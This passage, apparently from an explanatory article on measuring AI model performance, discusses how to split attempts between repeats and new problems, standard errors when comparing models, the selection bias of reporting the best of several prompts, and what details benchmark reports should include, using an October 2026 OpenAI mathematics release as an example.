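Eight attempts at each of 100 problems give an average score with an error of 4.0 points as an estimate for the larger pool the problems come from. Using the same 800 attempts on 800 different problems would reduce the error to 1.8 points. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend making about two attempts per problem when estimating an average score, and using the remaining attempts on new problems. Estimating pass^8 or pass@8, however, takes at least eight attempts per problem. Extra attempts also can't make up for a very small test. McFadyen and colleagues had only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one was worth 8.3 points.

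The formula assumes that the problems are a random sample from a larger pool. A fixed benchmark arguably isn't one, because its designers chose the problems deliberately and every model faces the same list. For someone who only wants to know how well a model does on that list, all the uncertainty comes from the attempts, not from the difficulty of the problems, and more attempts keep reducing it, as the last column shows.

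Comparing two models on the same problems is often closer to this second case, because an unusually hard set of problems lowers both scores. Suppose a second model matches the first on the invented test, except that its success rate is 0.4 on the 30 problems where the first has 0.3, so its true score is three points higher. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points, so a test could easily miss the difference by chance. With 16 attempts per problem, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the difference is fairly clear. Allowing for the choice of problems raises this error only slightly, because the second model's advantage varies little from problem to problem.

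The objection therefore limits Bay and Yearick's advice but doesn't refute it, because extra attempts are still worthwhile for ranking models on a fixed list of problems. But people usually use a benchmark score to judge how a model will do on other problems of the same kind, and for that purpose a score from 100 problems stays uncertain by several points, however many times the tester repeats them.

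### What to report

Published results often leave out details that readers need to interpret them. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, announcements and leaderboards that describe results on the same tests the team used. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 56% did not state the number of runs per task, and 46% did not state how many answers the model could submit in a run. Some may have given no token limit because there was none, but every result comes from some number of runs, which could have been stated.

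For readers to interpret a score, a report should include:

- the number of attempts at each problem, whether they were independent or follow-up retries, and the limits on tokens, time and cost;
- the single-attempt score, alongside any pass@k or pass^k;
- the method of choosing the final answer, such as a vote, a scoring model, a test suite or the answer key;
- any feedback the model received between attempts;
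- the total cost, including failed attempts and checking;
- every prompt, setting and agent setup that the tester tried, including those that did badly.

It also helps to publish the number of successes on each problem, so that readers can estimate pass@k and pass^k for any *k* up to the number of independent attempts. If the score was still rising at the highest attempt limit tested, the whole curve is more useful than its last point, which is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

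The last item on the list matters because choosing the best of several setups is a kind of retry. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on the invented test, with one attempt per problem, and none of the prompts changes the model's real success rates. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the highest of the ten will be about five points too high on average. The tester would report about 50% instead of 45%, and a reader who saw only the best result couldn't tell that the improvement was luck. Running the chosen prompt again and reporting the new score removes this upward bias.

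OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 shows why readers need to know how many problems a model attempted. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

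Readers need the figure of 4,000 because 372 results could have come from a model that succeeds on most problems or on one in a hundred. Given that total, a mathematician with a similar problem can expect roughly a one in eleven chance of progress from a similar effort. The number of manuscripts would be a poor measure of success, since there were almost two for every problem. The category "solutions or progress" also combines finished proofs with partial results. The 9% is not an upper limit on what the model can do, because most of the other 3,600 or so problems had only one prompt.
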